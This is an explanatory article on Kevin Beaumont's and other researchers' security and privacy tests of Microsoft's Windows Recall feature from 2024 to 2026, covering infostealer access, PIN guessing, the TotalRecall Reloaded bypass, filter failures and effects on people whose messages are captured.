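# Kevin Beaumont's assessment of the redesigned Microsoft Recall

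## How Recall was rebuilt and what Beaumont judged improved

Recall is a Windows 11 feature that saves pictures of the screen every few seconds and makes them searchable, so users can find things they saw earlier, such as a web page, a chat or a spreadsheet shown in a meeting. Microsoft announced it in May 2024 along with Copilot+ PCs, a new class of Windows computers with a chip fast enough to run Microsoft's AI features locally. Recall runs only on these PCs.

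Kevin Beaumont is a security researcher who writes the blog DoublePulsar. He previously worked at Microsoft as a senior threat intelligence analyst, according to HITB's *Ex-Microsoft security expert torches Windows' new 'Recall' feature*. He attacked the first version of Recall before it shipped, though in the same month he also published a post praising Microsoft's new emphasis on security. Microsoft withdrew Recall days before the launch. When a rebuilt version came back in April 2025, he tested it and found it much better, with reservations.

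### How Recall works

Recall takes a screenshot every five seconds if something on the screen has changed, according to heise online's *Microsoft's AI assistant Recall is a security risk*. Software on the computer then extracts the text from the image using optical character recognition. Recall stores this text with the image, the time, the window title and how long the application was in use. Microsoft calls the result a snapshot, which Beaumont said was a softer word for a screenshot.

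Recall indexes its snapshots so that users can search them. Some of the search simply matches words. The rest uses a "semantic index", which Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes as turning text and images into vectors, lists of numbers that are close together when the things they represent have similar meanings. A search can therefore find a picture by what it shows, even if no caption names it. Beaumont noticed his copy classifying the rabbits in Skyrim, a fantasy video game. To find a snapshot and open it, the user types a query or scrolls back along a timeline.

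All of this happens on the computer itself, and Microsoft says it receives no snapshots. On a machine with a one-terabyte drive, the first version of Recall set aside 150 gigabytes for snapshots, which Beaumont estimated was enough for well over six months.

### The objection of 2024

Within two weeks of the announcement, Beaumont got Recall running on a computer without the AI chip and described his findings in *Stealing everything you’ve ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC*. Recall was on by default and stored the text it extracted as plain text in an ordinary database file in the user's own folder. *Privacy of Windows Copilot+ Recall* (Tsai, 2024), a running collection of comment, quotes Tom Warren of The Verge as saying that the set-up screen had no switch for turning Recall off, only a box to tick for opening the settings afterwards.

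Defenders of the design said that the data stayed on the computer and that Windows encrypted the disk. Beaumont replied that disk encryption helps if a thief steals the laptop. Once the owner has signed in, however, Windows decrypts files for any program the owner runs, including infostealers, malware that copies passwords, files and other data and sends them to an attacker. Several days of Recall's text came to about 90 kilobytes, so malware could send months of it over an average broadband connection in seconds.

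Beaumont tested the theft on himself by running an off-the-shelf infostealer on a machine protected by Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, the company's security product for businesses. Defender recognised the malware but took more than ten minutes to start its automatic clean-up, and by then his Recall data had long since been stolen. One machine and one infostealer are a small sample, but he only needed to show that the theft was possible, and others soon repeated the important step. *Windows Recall Demands An Extraordinary Level Of Trust That Microsoft Hasnt Earned*, Packet Storm's copy of an Ars Technica article, reports that its testers found and read the raw data just as easily on their own computer.

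Zac Bowden of Windows Central, whom Tsai also quotes, agreed that Microsoft had done the bare minimum but called the outrage somewhat overblown. He pointed out that malware can access all of a user's documents and photos while the user is signed in, and most people don't constantly worry about that. This would be a strong argument if Recall held only copies of files already on the disk. But, as Tsai answered, Recall also held things the user had deleted and things that had appeared on the screen but were never saved.

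### Withdrawal and return

Microsoft backed down in two steps, both recorded in its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024). On 7 June 2024 it promised that Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on. Recall would also require Windows Hello, which signs users in by face, fingerprint or PIN, and would decrypt snapshots only after the user had signed in that way. On 13 June, five days before the launch, Microsoft pulled Recall from the new computers. It would go first to the Windows Insider Program, whose volunteers test Windows features before general release.

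Beaumont was pleased with the promises but did not take them on trust. "I'll believe it is encrypted when I see it," he wrote, and a few days before the planned launch he reported that a handful of commands still opened the database. On the day of the withdrawal, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a US House committee that Microsoft had designed Recall to be off by default. Beaumont pointed out that Microsoft's documentation described it as on by default.

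Microsoft had spoken of an Insider build in "the coming weeks". According to Vivian Voss's timeline, it later aimed for October, then December, and released the build in November 2024. At first the build ran only on Copilot+ PCs with Qualcomm's Snapdragon processors. On 10 April 2025, by Tsai's chronology, Microsoft put Recall into the Release Preview channel, the last stage of Insider testing before public release. Microsoft made Recall generally available on 25 April, announcing it in *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (2025), with "preview" still in the feature's name.

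### The redesign of September 2024

Microsoft published the architecture of the rebuilt Recall on 27 September 2024, two months before anyone outside could try it.

Recall now takes snapshots only if the user turns them on during set-up. This protects people who click through every screen of a new computer and would never have known that Recall was recording. How well it protects them depends on the design of the set-up screen. Trent Harvey, another of the commentators in Tsai's collection, complained that the version Microsoft showed in June put the "Yes, save" button where people are used to pressing "Next". At work, an IT department can forbid Recall but cannot turn on snapshots for an employee.

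A user who does not want Recall can also remove it completely, including the AI models it runs on. This option appeared in Windows at the start of September. Microsoft first called it a bug, then made it official by the end of the month. Removal matters because somebody else can turn a dormant feature back on. In June, Beaumont had found that he could enable Recall on a machine remotely and disable the icon that shows it is running. In the rebuilt version, changing any security setting requires Windows Hello, and Recall reverts to safe defaults if it detects tampering with the settings.

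The biggest change is in storage. Recall encrypts each snapshot with a separate key, and it also encrypts the semantic index, since the vectors can carry private information. The computer's security chip, the Trusted Platform Module, protects the keys, which are tied to the user's Windows Hello identity. An infostealer that copies the files, as Beaumont's did in 2024, should now get encrypted data. Moving the files to another computer should not help, because the chip stays in the original one. Tying the keys to one user is also meant to keep out other users of the same computer. In the first version, Beaumont and Ars Technica had both read a Recall database from a second account.

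Recall must still decrypt the data before anybody can use it, which is the problem Beaumont raised at the start. Microsoft's answer is the enclave, a region of memory that Windows isolates from other programs. The isolation comes from the hypervisor, a layer of software that runs underneath Windows, so even an administrator, or malware that has taken over the core of the operating system, should be unable to read it. Recall decrypts and searches the snapshots inside the enclave, and only the search results leave it.

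Those results have to be readable, of course, and the window that displays them runs outside the enclave. Microsoft's design treats that window as untrusted. The background service that fetches the results runs as a "protected process", the same mechanism that shields antivirus software from interference, to make it harder for malware to read them out of memory. The idea is that an attacker should get at most what the user has just asked for, and never the keys or the whole archive. (In March 2026 Beaumont reported that an ordinary program could read the database all the same.)

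Recall requires Windows Hello authentication before it shows anything. This is meant to stop a colleague or relative who sits down at an unlocked computer, as well as malware that waits for the owner to sign in and then, in Microsoft's phrase, tries to "ride along". To guard against such malware, the authorisation expires after a while and Recall limits the rate of requests. Users must first enrol a face or fingerprint. They can then use a PIN as a fallback, so a broken camera or fingerprint reader doesn't lock them out of their history.

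These measures protect snapshots that Recall has already saved. The sensitive information filter is supposed to stop Recall from saving the most dangerous ones. It is on by default and looks for passwords, national ID numbers and credit card numbers, using the software libraries behind Purview, Microsoft's product for protecting companies' confidential information. Recall also skips private browsing windows in supported browsers, and users can exclude particular applications and websites.

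The filter reversed Microsoft's position from May 2024, when the company warned in its FAQ that Recall would not hide passwords or financial account numbers. But Microsoft said only that filtering "helps reduce" the storage of such details, and testers later found plenty that got past it.

### Waiting for something to test

Beaumont called the September plans "much more robust" overall. He also noted how often Microsoft's account had changed. The company had first said that Recall could not be uninstalled, then that it could. A few months earlier it had said that it did not develop Recall under its Secure Future Initiative, an internal programme that is supposed to put security first, and now it said that it had. Beaumont wanted hands-on tests before believing any of it. He expected testing to be difficult because Microsoft had locked the new version to Copilot+ PCs, and he had done his own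 work in 2024 on a machine that was not one.

Beaumont approved when Microsoft postponed the Insider build at the end of October. He wrote that the company should take its time and that Recall probably needed six months with Insiders and a bug bounty, which pays researchers who report flaws, so that attacks would not all surface on release day. It got five months. After the build came out, Beaumont heard that the existing bounty for Insider software covered Recall. As he read the rules, a researcher could earn at most $20,000.

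Beaumont was less patient with the press. That autumn, Microsoft was getting friendly coverage for calling Recall one of the most secure experiences it had built, although nobody could examine the software without signing a non-disclosure agreement. SecurityWeek's *Controversial Windows Recall AI Search Tool Returns With Proof-of-Presence Encryption, Data Isolation*, for instance, reported a complete overhaul of the security architecture based on Microsoft's account, the only one available in September. Beaumont pointed out that Microsoft had also called the first version secure.

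By April 2025, outsiders had been able to run the new Recall for months, and Beaumont thought little had changed. Pixel Envy's *Microsoft Is Bringing Recall Back to Windows* quotes his complaint that there had been "zero published research on Copilot Recall in almost a year", only news articles that reprinted Microsoft's talking points. Elsewhere he wrote that the security industry was "asleep at the wheel".

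"Zero" was a little harsh, because Avram Piltch of Tom's Hardware had published a test of the sensitive information filter in December 2024, with poor results. But that test couldn't show whether the enclave and the keys were secure, and Microsoft's claims rested mostly on those. Microsoft said that its own team of attackers had spent months trying to break Recall, and that an outside security firm had reviewed the design and also tried to break it. Both reviews may have been thorough, but the announcement didn't include the firm's name or any findings, so readers couldn't judge.

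### "Much better"

Beaumont published his examination of Recall on DoublePulsar on 21 April 2025, four days before the general release. He summed up Recall as "much better from a security and privacy point of view". In the next sentence, he wrote that his partner had got into his Recall history in five minutes by guessing his PIN.

Nick Heer, who writes Pixel Envy, summarized the improvements Beaumont credited as a better setup process and better security. Beaumont's earlier posts suggest which changes mattered to him. In June 2024 he had welcomed the switch to opt-in, the Windows Hello requirement and the encrypted database, subject to seeing them work. Later that year he called it a "smart move" to ship the business versions of Windows with Recall disabled, which he had asked for in June. A company has to enable the feature before its staff can use it.

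Other people's summaries were less favorable than Beaumont's own. The newsletter This Week in Security headlined its item on his post "Slightly better, but not by much", a verdict that is easy to mistake for Beaumont's.

Beaumont's wording seems fair as a comparison with the 2024 version of Recall, which recorded people who had never asked for it and left the text in a file that any infostealer could copy. Under Microsoft's new design, people who don't turn Recall on have no archive to steal, and an infostealer that only copies files gets nothing it can read. The gain is less certain for people who do turn it on. They still build up months of screen history on one computer, and its privacy depends on how hard it is for another person to pass the Windows Hello check, or for a program to take advantage of the check once the owner has passed it.

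## Who can open the stored record

Two kinds of attacker could realistically get past that check. One is a person at the keyboard who poses as the owner. The other is malware running in the owner's account, which can wait for the owner to pass the check and then take the data. Beaumont tried the first approach in April 2025 and the second in March 2026.

### The guessed PIN

For the first test, Beaumont had his partner use his computer with Recall turned on. In about five minutes, she guessed his Windows Hello PIN and could read, through Recall, his old conversations from Signal, a messaging app that people choose for its strong encryption. These included some messages that no longer existed in Signal.

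Signal's and Recall's encryption both worked. Signal encrypts messages in transit but has to decrypt them to display them, and Recall takes its screenshot while they are on screen. Recall encrypts the screenshot, but Windows accepts the PIN as proof of identity, so anyone who enters Beaumont's PIN can open it.

Microsoft intended the PIN only as a fallback after set-up. According to Microsoft's support page *Privacy and control over your Recall experience*, Recall requires a Windows Hello check every time it opens, and users must have a face or fingerprint enrolled. But that rule only covers enrolment, and somebody else can still get in with the PIN. The Register later did so over a remote connection, without a face or fingerprint.

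The design also includes rate limits and what Microsoft calls "anti-hammering", which it presents as protection against malware. Jackson (2025), in *Microsoft Rolls Recall Feature Out to General Public After Privacy Backlash*, explains that these measures detect and block repeated or automated attempts to access the data. They make sense against a program that tries every combination, because the protection Landymore describes in *Microsoft’s AI Secretly Copying All Your Private Messages* is a four-digit PIN, and a computer could try all 10,000 possibilities quickly if nothing slowed it down.

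A partner can guess a PIN without trying all 10,000 numbers, because she may know the birthdays and anniversaries that people like to use, or may have watched the user type it. Beaumont's summary of the test gives the time his partner took but not the number of guesses. Any limits on his machine still allowed her enough attempts, so rate limits are poor protection against someone who knows the user. Often nobody has to guess, because, as Jackson points out, the PIN is usually the one that unlocks the PC, and people in a household may share it for convenience.

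This example involves only one couple and one PIN, so it doesn't show how often such a guess would succeed, and a long random PIN would probably have been too hard to guess. But a better PIN does little to protect someone living with a controlling partner, who can demand the PIN or insist that the owner unlock Recall.

A controlling partner who knew the PIN could always sign in and read whatever was on the computer, but the owner could delete a message to a friend or an email to a solicitor. With Recall on, deleting the original is no longer enough to hide it. When Beaumont tested the first version in 2024, he warned that screenshots of a deleted email stayed in Recall until the user remembered to purge them. He gave the same warning about disappearing messages, which an app deletes for both sides after a set time.

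The owner can erase snapshots by application or time range, exclude an application in advance, or use a private browsing window. All of these require knowing how Recall works, and a partner who checks regularly might notice a gap in the timeline. The partner could presumably remove an application from the excluded list too, because Recall protects its settings with the same Windows Hello check. The set-up rule gives some protection because, if Microsoft's design works as described, the PIN alone is not enough to turn Recall on for the first time in someone else's account.

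A repeat of Beaumont's test today would find less from Signal. A month after he published it, Signal announced in jlund's *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (2025) that its Windows 11 app would block screenshots of chats by default. Beaumont tried the update and found it worked. The update cannot remove pictures Recall has already saved, and it covers only Signal.

### Beaumont's finding of March 2026

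On 11 March 2026, Beaumont reported on Mastodon, a social network, that malware could also read the stored record. CSO Online's *Microsoft’s Windows Recall still allows silent data extraction* (2026) quotes his post: "Yep, you can just read the database as a user process." A user process is a program running with the signed-in user's ordinary rights, without administrator rights. An infostealer that somebody opens by mistake normally runs this way.

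Beaumont added that the database held "all manner of fields that aren't publicly disclosed for tracking the user's activity". Microsoft had disclosed some activity tracking in 2024, such as window titles and links for reopening items. Beaumont claims there is more, but he doesn't identify the extra fields in the quoted lines.

Beaumont's test triggered no alerts from antivirus software or from endpoint detection and response, the products companies use to spot suspicious behaviour on their computers. In 2024, Microsoft's own security product did recognise the infostealer he used, though too late. The two results are only roughly comparable because the 2024 malware was well known, and security products recognise known malware more easily than a researcher's experiment, though criminals can write new programs too.

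The quoted lines also don't describe Beaumont's method. They don't say whether the owner had to pass the Windows Hello check first, or whether his program decrypted the database itself or collected data that Recall had already decrypted. If the program needed no check, Recall users would be nearly as exposed to malware as in 2024. Otherwise, malware would have to either wait for the owner to open Recall or prompt the owner to unlock it.

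Beaumont's 2025 judgement that the redesigned Recall was "much better" needs qualifying. It still holds for people who never turn Recall on. For people who do use it, the rebuilt storage had seemed to keep infostealers out, but after March 2026 it looks more like an obstacle that malware developers can get around with some extra work.

### TotalRecall Reloaded

Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, has publicly explained how such an attack can work. Hagenah is an executive director at SIX Group, a financial infrastructure company in Zürich. In 2024 he wrote TotalRecall, a tool that extracted unencrypted data from the first version of Recall. On 6 March 2026, five days before Beaumont's post, he sent Microsoft the source code of a successor, TotalRecall Reloaded, which he made public in April. CSO Online describes Beaumont's work as a separate test that led to a similar conclusion, so the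 two men may have used different methods.

Hagenah did not break the encryption, which he considers sound. He called the enclave, the isolated memory where Recall decrypts its data, "rock solid", according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*. But to show snapshots on the screen, Recall passes the decrypted pictures and text to a display program outside the enclave. That program has no special protection, so other software running as the same user can interfere with it and take the data.

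The owner still has to unlock Recall, but Hagenah's tool can wait until they do so in normal use. Malware can also bring up the genuine Windows security prompt, according to Tech Brew's *Is it time to recall Windows 11?* (2026), and an owner who is used to seeing the prompt may well approve it.

Microsoft had treated the display program as untrusted from the start and relied on other limits, such as the expiring authorisation, to contain the damage. Hagenah says those limits don't contain it, because his tool "silently holds the door open behind you" and then extracts everything Recall has captured, regardless of what the owner was looking for.

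iTnews reports that Hagenah could also extract screenshots and read some metadata without any Windows Hello check, and that a program on a standard account could delete Recall's data. An intruder could use such a program to destroy evidence that investigators might need after a break-in.

Hagenah proposed a quick fix and a lasting one. The quick fix is to protect the display program from interference by other software, as Microsoft already does for the background service that fetches Recall's results. He told CSO Online that this would block his technique and make attacks harder in general.

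The lasting fix would keep decrypted snapshots away from unprotected programs altogether. Recall could draw its window inside a protected process, or the protected part of the system could put the finished image on the screen without giving the window the underlying data. Hagenah acknowledges that this would take more effort, but he thinks nothing less would stop the whole class of attack.

Publishing the source code was risky because criminals can download it too. Hagenah said he did it so that security companies could learn to detect the technique before attackers worked it out for themselves. Beaumont reported that no alert had gone off, which suggests that the companies could not yet reliably detect it.

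### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft closed Hagenah's case on 3 April 2026, four weeks after he submitted it, telling him that the behaviour was not "a bypass of a security boundary" and involved no unauthorised access to data. A security boundary is a separation that Microsoft commits to defend, such as the one between two users' accounts. Microsoft recognises no such boundary between programs that the same user runs. As Tech Brew explains, Windows deliberately lets these programs interact, and antivirus software relies on this. As of mid-April, no fix appeared to be coming.

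The reply is reasonable as a statement about Windows in general. Malware running as the user can already read that user's documents, and Microsoft has never promised otherwise. The support page states that the security protecting Recall's content "is the same for any content you have on your device".

Microsoft had presented the rebuilt Recall as safer than an ordinary folder. In September 2024 it wrote that the expiring authorisation "restricts attempts by latent malware" to ride along with the owner's sign-in, and iTnews reports that it cited the same design when it answered Hagenah. Hagenah complains that malware riding along in this way is exactly what the design was meant to restrict. That seems right, even if the flaw falls outside Microsoft's definition of a vulnerability. Malware seeking the full archive does now have to get the owner to unlock Recall first, which was unnecessary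 in 2024, but this is a weak defence of the word "restricts" if one unlocking is enough to lose the whole archive.

### Could malware take its own screenshots?

Another argument in Microsoft's favor is that malware running as the user can take screenshots without Recall. If an attacker can already watch everything the owner does, access to Recall might seem to add very little.

Malware that stays on a computer for months can build up its own record of what the owner does after the infection, which could include things Recall tries to leave out, such as private browsing windows. An attacker with that much time and access has less need of Recall.

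The argument fails for anything on the screen before the infection, which malware can't capture but Recall may have saved. According to Jackson, Recall by default keeps snapshots until they approach the storage limit, though users can choose to delete them after a set period such as 30 or 180 days. At one snapshot every five seconds, Recall could save up to 5,760 in an eight-hour day and about a million in 180 such days. The real number is lower because the screen doesn't always change. Malware would have to run unnoticed for half a year to collect a similar record itself, but with Recall it only has to run once, because the computer has already saved the snapshots and extracted their text.

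The difference is larger for deleted material. New screenshots can't show an email that the owner deleted months ago, but Recall may still have a picture of it. Tsai gave the same answer in 2024 when Zac Bowden pointed out that malware can read a user's files anyway.

How much Recall exposes depends partly on the owner's settings. Keeping snapshots for 30 days exposes about a month of past activity, and leaving the default in place may expose far more. Hagenah accepts that the number of possible victims is limited, because Recall runs only on Copilot+ PCs and users have to turn it on. He is more worried about targeted surveillance, which he called "absolutely realistic". An attacker interested in one particular person could find months of that person's activity worth the trouble of writing malware for Recall.

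## What Recall still records, including other people's messages

An intruder can take only what Recall has saved, and the sensitive information filter should keep it from saving the most damaging details. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers* quotes Microsoft on snapshots that show such details: "When detected, Recall won't save or store those snapshots." So Recall should discard the whole snapshot, not blank out those details and keep the rest.

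To do this, the software has to recognise a card number in any program or on any website. Microsoft admits that the work is unfinished. It asks users to report details that get through and invites them to share anonymously which apps and sites they have excluded. Missed details can cause harm because they become searchable.

### Beaumont's card details

In April 2025 Beaumont tried the filter on Microsoft's own account page, where it should have had a good chance of working. Recall saved and indexed a valid card number and its security code.

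Beaumont guessed that his browser, Vivaldi, was the cause, and it may have contributed. Microsoft says that excluding particular websites works only in supported browsers, and it names Edge, Firefox, Opera and Chrome as examples but not Vivaldi. The sensitive information filter, however, may not depend on the browser in the same way. It had also failed in Microsoft's own browser, Edge, four months earlier, when Tom's Hardware caught Recall saving a Social Security number from an open form.

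Beaumont advised people to pause Recall before they shop online. They can do this easily from an icon in the corner of the screen, but they have to remember to do it every time. Later in 2025, Beaumont found the icon missing after a Windows update, while Recall was still recording. Until he restarted the computer and the icon came back, he didn't have the usual reminder that Recall was running or the quick way to pause it.

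A user can also permanently exclude a shop's or bank's website. According to Microsoft's *Filtering apps, websites, and sensitive information in Recall*, entering a bank's main web address also excludes its account pages, and Windows checks that the address exists to catch typing errors. This is less useful for a shop someone is visiting for the first time than for a bank they use every week.

### Two tests by Avram Piltch

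Avram Piltch tested the filter for Tom's Hardware in December 2024, when only Windows Insiders had the rebuilt Recall, and again for The Register, which published the results on 1 August 2025. BornCity's *Microsoft Recall still collect credit card data and passwords (July 2025)* (2025) summarises the second test, and Tom's Guide's *Microsoft's Windows Recall is reportedly still capturing passwords and Social Security numbers* adds several cases. The table covers both tests.

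| What was on the screen | Test | Did Recall save it? |
|---|---|---|
| Card details on the payment pages of two online shops | December 2024 | No |
| Card number, username and password in Notepad, next to the words "Capital One Visa" | December 2024 | Yes |
| Loan application in Edge with a name, date of birth and Social Security number | December 2024 | Yes |
| Piltch's own web page asking for a credit card number | December 2024 | Yes |
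| Card details on a Microsoft page | August 2025 | No |
| Test payment page without phrases such as "Checkout page" | August 2025 | Yes |
| Bank login details, account number and routing number | August 2025 | No |
| Bank home page, balance and deposits | August 2025 | Yes |
| PayPal password and transactions | August 2025 | No |
| PayPal username on the login page | August 2025 | Yes |
| Passport photo, fully visible | August 2025 | No |
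| Passport photo, partly behind another window | August 2025 | Yes, the visible part |
| "My SS#" in a Word document | August 2025 | No |
| The same entry with the label "Soc. #" | August 2025 | Yes |
| List of usernames and passwords without labels | August 2025 | Yes |

Whether the filter works seems to depend largely on the words around the sensitive detail. PC Gamer's *New report alleges Microsoft Recall is still screenshotting credit card numbers* says the filter usually worked in the second test when words like "password" or "pay" were on the screen. The Word document is the clearest evidence, because Piltch changed only the label and got the opposite result.

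Labels did not always help in the first test. Recall saved a credit card number from Piltch's web form even though the form had an instruction to enter one. In the second test, Recall saved the details on the test payment page after the telltale phrases were removed, which suggests it would have filtered the page with them in place. If so, Microsoft had probably improved the filter between the tests, although the two pages may have differed in other ways.

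Some of the results marked "yes" are not clear failures. Microsoft designed the filter to catch card details, passwords and identification numbers, but not bank balances. That omission matters because a thief could use a balance to decide whether somebody is worth defrauding. The filter did fail when it missed the unlabelled passwords and the Social Security numbers, since it was designed to catch both.

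Piltch invented most of the details he typed in December, but he repeated the test with a card of his own and got the same results. Using only invented numbers could have made the test unfair, because a real card number contains a check digit that software can use to reject random strings.

The second test also conflicts with Beaumont's. Piltch entered card details into a Microsoft page, and the fields were blank in the snapshots. Recall may have kept snapshots from before he typed and discarded the later ones, which is how Microsoft says the filter works. Microsoft may also have fixed the fault Beaumont found, or the results may differ because of the browser or the exact page. We can't tell which from one trial each.

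### How often does the filter fail?

These tests show that the filter misses sensitive details in ordinary situations, such as when people fill in PDF forms or keep passwords in text files.

The tests don't measure how often Recall saves sensitive details in normal use. It saved them in three of the five situations in the December test, but Piltch designed those situations to probe the filter, so the 60 percent rate can't be applied to an ordinary week. The filter's success on both shop pages is also weak evidence, because a filter that failed on half of all shop pages would still have a one-in-four chance of getting both right. Piltch ran both tests, so Beaumont's is the only separate check.

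A useful estimate of the filter's failure rate would require testing hundreds of screens that reflect what people do, in several browsers and languages. Even a low failure rate could matter to someone who keeps snapshots for a long time. Suppose the filter caught 99 out of every 100 screens with card details. Someone who opened such a screen twice a week would still have about one in the archive, on average, after a year.

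The Register's test appears to be the latest published. It is sixteen months old, and Microsoft may have improved the filter since.

### Reading the snapshots from another computer

In both tests, Piltch also checked whether he could access his saved snapshots remotely. He connected to the Copilot+ PC through TeamViewer, a common remote-control program, and opened Recall with the fallback PIN.

An attacker would need both remote access and the PIN. Piltch acknowledged that strangers don't usually get remote access to someone's desktop without permission, but fraudsters who pose as technical support often talk people into giving it. One who also obtained the PIN could search months of snapshots for anything the filter missed. Beaumont's partner had to sit at his computer to read his messages, but Piltch's test showed that physical access isn't necessary.

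### The photo of a famous friend

The filter does not screen for private photos or messages about somebody's health, which, unlike card numbers and passwords, have no recognisable form.

Beaumont sent somebody a disappearing message with an unpublished photo of a famous friend. Recall captured the message and, according to the account Landymore quotes, "indexed the photo of the person by name". Recall either recognised the face or took the name from text on the screen. After the message disappeared from the chat, the snapshot remained outside the messaging app's control, and Beaumont could have exported the picture from it.

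Because Recall indexes its snapshots, they pose a greater privacy risk than a forgotten screenshot in a folder. An intruder with five minutes at the keyboard is unlikely to find one photo by scrolling through several months of snapshots, but can search for a celebrity's name. Beaumont thought the technology impressive, but added, "From a privacy perspective, there are landmines everywhere."

In this example Beaumont, the sender, had chosen to turn on Recall on his own computer and could delete the snapshot. If he had sent the photo from a phone and only the recipient had Recall, he wouldn't have had that control. When the recipient opened the message on a Copilot+ PC, Recall would take a snapshot of the photo on the screen and index it. After the message disappeared from both devices on schedule, the picture would stay on the recipient's computer for as long as the recipient's settings allowed.

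Recall doesn't notify people when it captures their messages, and the chat looks the same either way, so senders can't tell whether the recipient's computer has kept a copy. Recall is opt-in, but only the person setting up the PC gets the choice, so senders haven't agreed to it.

Disappearing messages have never offered much protection against a recipient who is determined to keep a copy, since they can take a screenshot or photograph the screen with a phone. The messages are more useful between people who trust each other, because they limit what a thief or a jealous partner can find on the recipient's computer a year later. Recall can undo that protection even if the recipient is honest and has forgotten that Recall is on.

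The famous friend is in an even weaker position, having taken no part in the conversation. The same is true of a child named in a confidential school record that a teacher opens, or a company whose figures appear on a supplier's screen. *Disable Microsoft Recall by default*, a post on the Invantive forum, recommends turning off Recall's screen captures, partly because they can include other companies' confidential figures and people who don't know that Recall is active.

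Beaumont recommended that anyone about to discuss something sensitive with a Windows user "check if they have Recall enabled first". This is sensible for two friends planning a difficult conversation, but it depends on the other person knowing whether Recall is enabled. It is impractical in a group chat, where a single member with Recall enabled can record everyone's messages.

### How apps keep themselves out of Recall

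Blocking Recall would be easier if the messaging app could do it for everyone. Beaumont complained that apps had no proper way to do this. Ars Technica reported in May 2025 that he had found Microsoft still gave developers no way to stop Recall from indexing what their apps displayed.

Taken literally, that is slightly overstated. Microsoft's developer guidance describes a setting that shows a window's contents only on the monitor and leaves the window blank everywhere else, including in Recall. But the setting blocks screen capture in general, so an app that uses it against Recall also stops its users from taking their own screenshots.

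Recall can leave out a browser's private windows and still record the rest, and Microsoft publishes separate guidance for browser makers. Messaging apps have no equivalent for private chats.

Signal used the general setting anyway for the block it introduced on 21 May 2025. The feature, called "Screen security", marks the app's window the way video services mark films to prevent copying, so a screenshot of the window comes out blank. jlund wrote that Microsoft had left Signal "no other option". Beaumont tested the block and found that it worked. He pointed out that other developers could copy it because Signal's code is public.

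Signal warned that screen readers and magnifiers, which people with poor eyesight rely on, may not work properly with the block. Those users can turn it off, after a warning that Windows may then be able to capture their chats. They should not have to choose between reading their messages and keeping them private. Signal blamed Microsoft for not giving developers finer controls.

The setting affects only the computer it is on, so if the recipient turns it off and runs Recall, the sender's setting doesn't protect the message. Still, Signal turns the setting on by default, which makes the message much less likely to be recorded, because most people leave defaults alone. The default also protects people who have never heard of Recall. This protection relies on Windows continuing to respect the mark. Signal said it would have to stop supporting any platform that was no longer suitable for private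 apps.

Brave, a browser marketed on privacy, later began blocking Recall by default too. Beaumont welcomed the news and hoped Vivaldi would follow. For someone who shops in the browser, this kind of block is safer than the sensitive information filter because it doesn't have to detect which pages contain a card number.

### Citrix sessions

Beaumont also reported that Recall recorded Citrix sessions even with Citrix's protection against screen capture turned on. Citrix software lets employees work on a company computer from their own machine. The files stay on the company's servers and the employee's screen shows only a picture of them, which is partly why the software appeals to employers with confidential information. Because Recall saves images of the screen, confidential documents could end up in a searchable archive on an employee's personal laptop.

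Citrix, however, says in its documentation that its App Protection feature detects and blocks unauthorised screen capture, including by Recall, if the customer has a recent enough version and meets the other requirements. Beaumont's one-sentence report did not mention a version or the exact settings, so he may have tested an older release or a configuration that Citrix would consider incomplete.

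Citrix says its software now automatically detects computers running Recall, but an administrator has to set up the protection by hand. A company that has not set it up could easily receive a report that Recall is running on an employee's laptop while Recall keeps saving the session.

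## Who Beaumont thought should use Recall, and what became of it

Beaumont's overall verdict in April 2025 was that Recall was "very impressive" technology (quoted by Landymore) but full of privacy "landmines". He also thought Microsoft had positioned it wrongly by offering it to everyone who bought a Copilot+ PC, since he doubted that gamers, home users or many businesses would want it.

Even so, his advice had softened. In June 2024, even after Microsoft promised to encrypt the database, Beaumont told his followers not to enable Recall and to warn their families against it. In 2025 he wrote only that certain groups "should probably not enable" it, which implies that other people reasonably could. Judging by his tests, people living with a controlling partner have the most to lose, followed closely by people whose work involves other people's secrets.

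### Busy managers and everyone else

In 2024 Beaumont could think of one kind of person who would love Recall. Pixel Envy's *Inside the Copilot Recall ‘Disaster’* quotes his description of a manager with "too much to do and too little time", who could instantly look up what they had been doing about a subject a month earlier. He thought such people were a tiny share of Windows users and blamed an echo chamber inside Microsoft. On Mastodon he wrote, more rudely, that middle-aged business leaders who couldn't remember what they were doing were choosing which problems to solve. He offered no evidence for this guess about motives.

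His followers argued about whether even the manager needed Recall. Charlie Stross, a novelist and former computer journalist, said that operating systems had for decades been able to find documents by their contents. A product manager replied that the things colleagues send her are often in one of five other tools she uses at work, rather than on her computer. Recall can find them because it records whatever appears on the screen, wherever the file is. She still thought it wasn't worth the loss of privacy, and her husband agreed, though he could see how it would be useful.

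Beaumont was blunter about home users. "Most home users, it ain't," he wrote of the target audience just before Microsoft withdrew Recall. After hours of looking at reactions on YouTube and TikTok, he concluded that a photographic memory of what people do at home was putting buyers off. But people who comment on videos about a scandal are hardly a fair sample of Windows users, and they were reacting to a version of Recall that was on by default.

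Gamers have a practical reason to leave Recall off. Antivirus company Kaspersky's guide *Should you disable Microsoft Recall in 2025?* says that Recall keeps taking screenshots during a game, uses a lot of memory and loads the AI chip by up to 80 percent. It also drains the battery faster when the laptop is unplugged. Games run mostly on other chips, so this load doesn't make them 80 percent slower, but players get little benefit in return for the shorter battery life.

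### People with memory problems

Beaumont thought Recall could help people with mild cognitive impairment, provided that Microsoft made its uses and risks clear. People with this condition have noticeable trouble with memory or thinking but can usually still live independently. Unlike the manager in Beaumont's 2024 post, who had too much to remember, they may struggle to remember an ordinary amount. With Recall, they could search for a half-remembered appointment or web page without knowing which program it was in.

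One person who answered Beaumont in 2024 had such a user in mind, a woman they supported who was working with neurological complications. On bad days she would go down "20 blind alleys" on her computer, then give up for the day or phone for help, and the calls took at least an hour. The supporter had hoped for something like a constant coach, but Recall only helps people find what they have already seen and can't tell them what to do next.

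Microsoft makes the same case in its own publicity, which lists Recall among the accessibility features as "especially helpful for people with memory or cognitive challenges". In the same sentence, Microsoft asks who hasn't forgotten where they saw something online. This lends some support to Beaumont's complaint about positioning, since Microsoft mentions the people who might need Recall only briefly before returning to everyone else.

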